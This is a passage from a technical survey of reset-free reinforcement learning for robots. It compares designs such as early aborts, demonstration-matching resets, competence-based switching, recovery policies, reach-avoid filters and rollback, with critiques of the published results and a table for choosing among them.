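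*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reran the failure-aware method on a UR7e arm, with a person ready to take over the controls. The method reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 24.6%. The final policies succeeded in 77 of 100 trials, compared with 81 without the method, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's own system reduced human control to 14.6% of steps and succeeded in 88 trials. It intervenes when the estimated value of the attempt stops rising for a while. It is designed to catch a robot that is making no progress, whether or not the robot could return to the start.

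Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules for when their low-cost arm should call a person, using policies that were no longer learning. Under one rule the robot asked for help after two failures in a row, and under the other only when the cube was out of reach. Over 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 36% of execution time with the two-failure limit and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Placing attempts made right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as placing attempts overall (28 of 47). Failures therefore looked roughly independent, which would mean that two in a row did not make a third more likely.

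The most direct evidence about learned resets for large pre-trained models comes from simulation. Wu and colleagues gave SpatialVLA the extra task of moving the last object it had handled to any valid place on the table. The model did no better than with periodic resets alone. They explain that the reset task was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and that the robot could still get stuck while practising it. Their version had no early aborts, so the result doesn't show whether a learned check would have helped.

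## Other designs and when to prefer them

Since 2017, researchers have replaced nearly every part of Leave No Trace, including the states the reset policy returns to, the rule for switching between policies and the early abort itself. They seldom tested their versions against the original with its early aborts in place. A builder therefore can't tell from the published scores which design is best and has to choose mainly by each design's assumptions.

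### Returning to demonstrated states

The reset policy in Leave No Trace tries to return to the start, so every attempt must cover the whole distance to the goal. On a hard task, the forward policy may never succeed. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduces MEDAL, whose reset policy instead learns to visit the states that a demonstrator passed through while doing the task. This requires a few demonstrations, but the next attempt may then begin at the start, halfway along, or close to the goal, such as with the peg just above the hole in a peg-insertion task. MEDAL matched or beat earlier methods on three simulated tasks from the EARL benchmark, with a 40% gain on the hardest.

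Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, extended the method to camera images and a real arm, and called the result MEDAL++. Both versions train a classifier $C_b(s)$ to output 1 for demonstrated states and 0 for states that the reset policy visits. The reset policy then maximizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\big(1-C_b(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The reset policy receives a reward of about 2.3 in a state where the classifier outputs 0.9, and about 0.1 where it outputs 0.1. If the policy keeps returning to one demonstrated state, those visits enter the training data with the label 0. The classifier's output for that state then falls, and other demonstrated states become more rewarding by comparison. The process settles when the reset policy visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrator and the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere.

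MEDAL++ excludes the last few states of each demonstration from the reset policy's targets, so the reset policy has to move away from the goal. On a Franka Panda arm, people recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it, and the robot then practiced for 10 to 30 hours.

| Task | Success after imitation only | Success after practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
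| Grasp a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

These results are for the best saved version of each policy over 50 trials, so both columns look better than they would for a typical version. The comparison shows the value of practice but doesn't isolate the effect of choosing where to return. After the first half hour, a person reset the scene about once an hour, or once every 12,600 steps at the robot's rate of roughly 3.5 steps a second.

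MEDAL++ switches policies after a fixed number of steps and has no early abort. The robot sometimes got stuck even in states it could in principle have left. In Xie and colleagues' tests with irreversible states, plain MEDAL made little progress with only a few scheduled resets. MEDAL++ suits tasks where demonstrations are easy to record and objects mostly stay within reach.

Adding an early abort to MEDAL would take some care because the reset value would be a sum of classifier rewards. The scale of these rewards shifts whenever the classifier retrains, so a fixed abort threshold would become stricter or looser during training. A separate critic trained on a sparse reward for a completed reset would avoid this.

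### Switching when the agent is already competent

An early abort hands over control when the agent seems unlikely to get back to the start, whereas RISC, a method by Patil and colleagues, hands it over when the agent is confident that it can reach its current goal. They reason that if the forward policy can already finish the task from its current state, letting it do so teaches the agent little, and the steps are better spent in unfamiliar states. RISC applies the same rule when the agent is returning to the start.

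They define the competence of policy $\pi$ in state $s$ for goal $g$ as

$$F^\pi(s,g)=\gamma^{\,t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. At $\gamma=0.99$, a goal 50 steps away gives 0.61 and one 200 steps away gives 0.13. A network called the success critic learns this number from the rule

$$Q_F(s_t,a_t,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_{t+1},g)+(1-f(s_{t+1},g))\,\gamma\,Q_F(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},g)\big],$$

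where $f$ is 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. For the reset goal, this is the same quantity as a reset value with a reward of 1 for a completed reset. A builder who uses a sparse reset reward therefore already has half of the success critic.

The probability of switching at step $t$ of the current turn is

$$P(\text{switch})=F^\pi(s,g)\,(1-\beta^{t}),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The second factor holds switching back early in a turn, as do the minimum turn length and the limit on how many turns use the rule. With the published settings for the mug task, the rule starts at step 100 of at most 200, with $\beta=0.9$. By then $1-\beta^t$ exceeds 0.9999, so $\beta$ has practically no effect. Patil and colleagues found that tuning either the minimum length or the share of turns recovers most of the benefit, so a builder can probably start with one of those.

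The table below gives the average return of each method's best policy on the benchmark. Returns on the first three tasks range from 0 to 1. In the fourth, a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur walks to a set of goals, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Move mug | Close door | Insert peg | Minitaur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain alternation, returning to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −986 |
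| R3L, which returns to novel states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −186 |
| MEDAL | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | not applicable |
| RISC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −322 |
| Episodic training | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −42 |

RISC has or ties for the best reset-free score on three of the four tasks. Its lead over MEDAL on the peg is well within the margin of error, but it also works on Minitaur, where there are no demonstrations for MEDAL to match. Patil and colleagues write that RISC equals or beats episodic training on the door and the peg. In their results, it does so on the door and the mug, but on the peg it scored 0.42 against 1.00 for episodic training. The peg runs lasted seven million steps, or about 78 hours on a robot that takes 25 steps a second.

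In a grid world with four rooms, they compared RISC with an agent that turned back during a reset once its competence at returning fell below a threshold. That agent spent much more time than RISC in places it had already mastered. RISC kept visiting states where its value estimates were still wrong until it had learned the task.

RISC's preference for unfamiliar places is dangerous near a cliff. In the corridor with the pit, an agent with an untrained reset policy aborts in cell 2. Under RISC, the agent would be least likely to turn back there, because it doesn't yet know the way to its goal. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that RISC may not suit environments with irreversible states, and the benchmark has none. A builder could in principle combine the two rules, using early aborts to check every action and competence switching to shorten the safe turns, but they didn't test this.

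R3L's result on Minitaur suggests that resetting to novel states can help when there are no demonstrations and the robot can walk away from any position. But when a puck is near a table edge, a reset policy rewarded for reaching novel states would also be rewarded for pushing the puck off the table.

### Alternating without aborts

*SERL* describes no abort rule. The two policies that learned to move an object between bins took turns. *SERL* calls this a "simple recipe" and cautions that it may not be appropriate everywhere.

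The hardware removed much of the danger that an abort would otherwise have to handle. The object started and finished inside bins measuring 20 by 30 cm, which kept it within the arm's reach. The controller also limited how hard the arm could press. The learned policy sets a target position ten times a second, and a faster controller pulls the arm towards it like a damped spring, 1,000 times a second. *SERL* caps the gap between the target and the measured position at $\Delta$, so the spring-and-damper force can't exceed

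$$k_p\,\Delta+2k_d\,\Delta f,$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ the damping and $f$ the controller's frequency. The cap hardly slows free movement, but it stops a bad action from driving the gripper hard into the table.

If walls and a force limit can make every likely accident reversible, they take less effort than a reset critic, an ensemble and a threshold. They also protect the robot from the start of training, before any critic has learned anything. *SERL* didn't compare its recipe with a version that had aborts, so the result shows only that this task didn't need them.

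### Learning the danger before training starts

A Leave No Trace agent has to experience each kind of accident before it can avoid it. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) moved part of that experience to an earlier, supervised stage. They first collected transitions that included accidents, for example by driving the robot at the nearest obstacle on purpose. They then trained a safety critic and a recovery policy on this data, and both kept learning once the task policy started.

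The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of an accident,

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. If the value for a proposed action exceeds a limit $\varepsilon_{risk}$, the recovery policy acts for that step instead. The task policy gets control back as soon as it proposes an acceptable action, so an intervention can last a single step, while an early abort ends the whole attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full return to the start often impractical or inefficient, and their recovery policy only has to reach a safe state nearby.

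A safety critic and a reset critic tend to make opposite mistakes when they lack data. A safety critic trained on few accidents predicts almost no risk, so the check allows nearly every action. With few successful resets, a sparse reset value stays close to zero and the check blocks nearly every action. This may be why the data collected in advance mattered so much. On a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others, performance fell sharply without pre-training, but much less when the safety critic and recovery policy were pre-trained and then stopped learning. The main experiments on that task used 20,000 recorded transitions, though 1,000 were enough for good results.

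A robot with a low risk of an accident may also be unable to return to its starting state. For example, a puck wedged in a corner violates no constraint unless the designer lists that state as a violation. *Recovery RL* reduces accidents, but it resets the environment after every violation and completed episode, so it still needs something else to do the routine resets.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the program stores the result under the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns what happens when it makes that proposal. Without this relabeling, the task policy rarely completed the task, presumably because it kept proposing the same blocked actions. Relabeling would also be useful in Leave No Trace, where the forward critic has no data on what happens after an aborted proposal. A program could store each aborted proposal together with the state in which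 the forward policy next gets control, and apply a discount for the steps in between.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored methods by dividing successes by violations, after adding one to each. *Recovery RL* scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a da Vinci surgical research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The ratio exaggerates differences between small counts, since a method with 100 successes more than doubles its score by going from four violations to one. Leave No Trace was not among the five competing safety methods, so the experiments don't settle which design is better.

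On the block task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one trained without a model. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when an accident happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that in such cases the critic's signal could be used to call a person.

### Using a reset controller that already works

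A robot's own body is often easier to reset than the objects around it. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) trained a reset policy for the A1, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. They dropped the simulated robot from about half a metre at random angles, so that it landed on its side, its back or its feet. The policy earned reward for rolling the robot right side up and, once the robot was upright, also for matching a standing pose.

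The policy then worked on the real robot without further training, on a lawn, carpet, a doormat and memory foam. It ran after every attempt, whether or not the robot had fallen, and got the robot up faster than the manufacturer's routine, which takes more than 10 seconds. To keep the robot from wandering off, Smith and colleagues trained forward and backward walking together and chose whichever would bring it closer to its starting point, so they didn't need a separate policy to walk it back.

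This design has no early aborts, because it's acceptable for the robot to learn that a step was bad by falling over. It suits robots that survive their falls and can get up with the same movements almost anywhere. It wouldn't help retrieve a puck that has fallen on the floor.

Honda and colleagues used a fixed controller instead of training a reset policy. After their model car hits a wall, the controller simulates 3,000 possible command sequences over the next second and uses them to choose the car's movements. It drives at no more than 1 m/s so that the tires slip little and a simple model of the car is accurate enough. The learned driving policy resumes after 30 steps (1.5 seconds) without contact. People only had to place the car on the track and change its batteries.

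On the real track, the car trained with Honda and colleagues' method averaged 2.0 m/s, compared with 1.4 m/s for a car trained with the conventional value target, although they trained each version only once. An early abort might well have slowed the car, because the fastest line passes close to the walls and a cautious check would have kept the car away from them. Light collisions did little harm, and hoses along the track kept the car from leaving it. Honda and colleagues state that their method doesn't yet cover failures that the controller can't undo.

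### Backing the decision with a guarantee

Where even one accident would be too many, a learned estimate isn't enough. The filter that Begzadić and colleagues propose expresses its test for a safe return as a function $V(x,t)$ of the robot's state $x$ and the time $t$, which is zero or positive exactly when some controller can still get back in time. At each moment the filter picks the action $u$ closest to the action $u_{nom}$ that the learning agent wants, subject to

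$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{d}\nabla V^{\top}f(x,u,d)\;\ge\;-\alpha(V).$$

Here $f$ is the robot's equation of motion, $d$ is the disturbance, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is how fast the safety margin $V$ changes under the worst disturbance. The action may reduce the margin when it is large, but not once it reaches zero.

The filter gives the agent much more freedom early in an episode than late. With ten seconds left, the agent can swing far from the target, but near the deadline the filter's condition forces it back without a separate reset policy taking over. Leave No Trace instead uses an abort threshold that stays the same throughout the attempt.

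The proof relies on several conditions that a robot learning from scratch doesn't meet. The equations of motion must be known, bounded and free of sudden jumps, and the disturbances must stay within known limits. The robot must also be able to remain safely in the target region once it arrives, which is reasonable for a charging dock. Pushing and grasping fit these conditions poorly because forces change abruptly on contact.

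Begzadić and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated cart that swings up a pole, with some cart positions and pole angles marked as unsafe. Ordinary training was unsafe in 99.4% of episodes. A filter that only avoided unsafe states reduced this to 0.56% but left the cart far from the target at the end. The full filter reached 0.07%, and a version that began each episode where the last had ended reached zero. These percentages match 8, 1 and 0 unsafe episodes out of 1,420 for the three filters, so the last two are practically equal. The proof does not rule out the single failure, because it assumes that the filter acts continuously and uses the exact $V$, whereas a program applies it at separate time steps with an approximate $V$.

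The learning agent earned about as much reward with the filter as without it over the first ten seconds of each 15-second episode. The agent has to keep the filter after training because it learned to act with the filter correcting its actions.

The cart has four state variables, so storing $V$ on a grid with 50 points per variable takes about six million values. Eight variables would take 39 trillion. Begzadić and colleagues plan to approximate $V$ with a neural network for larger systems and partly unknown dynamics. The guarantee would then depend on the network's accuracy.

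### Restoring a saved state

Some systems, such as simulators, can go back to a saved state without acting. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, built this into the learning rule. Their agent takes a step, compares the outcome with what it expected, and returns to the previous state if the outcome is much worse. It undoes the step when

$$r'+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\;\le\;T\,Q(s,a),$$

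with $T=3$. The adjusted reward $r'$ includes a penalty for actions that the agent has rarely been able to reverse within a few steps.

Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is −10 in a grid world where each step costs 1 and falling off a cliff costs 100. An ordinary step is worth about −11, which is above the threshold of −30, so the agent keeps it. A fall is worth about −110, so the agent undoes it. The rule depends on the values being negative. If $Q(s,a)$ were +10, the threshold would be +30, and the agent would undo any step worth less than that, including nearly all good ones. A task with positive rewards needs a different condition, such as a fixed limit on how far the value may drop.

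Sorstkins and colleagues report 99.8% fewer falls and a 55% better reward in the cliff world. But the agent undid 3.4 steps per episode, while the ordinary learner fell 2.2 times, so it seems to have kept stepping off the cliff and going back. It needed 183 steps to finish, compared with 181 for the ordinary learner. Nearly all of the 220-point gain in reward comes from no longer counting the penalties for those 2.2 falls. The shortest route takes only 13 steps, and ordinary Q-learning usually finds it within a few hundred episodes. Averages this high over 100,000 episodes suggest that every episode began with an untrained agent, in which case the results are weak evidence of what the agent would eventually learn.

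In the ablation, all of the improvement came from restoring the state. An agent with only the penalty for irreversible actions performed 7% worse than ordinary learning in the cliff world and 2% worse in a taxi world.

If restoring a state takes no time or effort, none of this is a drawback, and rollback makes a reset policy unnecessary during training. On a physical table, someone has to do every rollback by hand. A policy trained with rollback may also have learned little about avoiding the cliff, so it needs testing with rollback turned off.

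### Large robot models still rely on people

Work on large vision-language-action models has so far mostly kept a person in the loop. *ALOE* (2026), a method for improving these models through real-world practice, still needs human supervision while the robot runs, and automated resets are the proposed next step. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Its critic also learns to detect when an attempt has stalled or gone backwards. People help by replaying demonstrations, returning the robot to a useful state to explore from, or guiding it by hand, which improved sample efficiency by a further 50%.

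*Find Something You Can't Do*, in which vision-language models run the practice loop, also describes two alternatives to a learned reset policy. In one, each task ends where the next begins. In the other, called Robot-Trains-Robot, a second robot resets a humanoid and catches its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tested a learned reset on a large model in simulation, but without early aborts. Training a large model with both doesn't yet seem to be established practice. Speed may be one obstacle, since the abort check has to run before every action, though a small separate critic could do the check.

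### Choosing a design

A builder can start with the first row of the table that fits. "None in practice" includes tasks where walls, trays or a force limit prevent irreversible states.

| Irreversible states | Prior data or model | Price of a manual reset | Design to try first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present or not | A system that can restore saved states | Nothing | Rollback |
| None in practice | Demonstrations of the task | Moderate | Alternation without aborts, returning to demonstrated states |
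| None in practice | None | Moderate | Alternation without aborts, with competence-based switching |
| Only falls or collisions that the robot survives | A simulator or simple model of the robot's body | High | A pre-trained or fixed reset controller |
| Present | Accurate equations of motion with few variables | Too high to accept even one accident | A reach-avoid filter |
| Present | Recorded accidents | High after an accident, low for routine resets | A pre-trained safety critic and recovery policy |
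| Present | None | Affordable early in training, costly later | Leave No Trace with early aborts |
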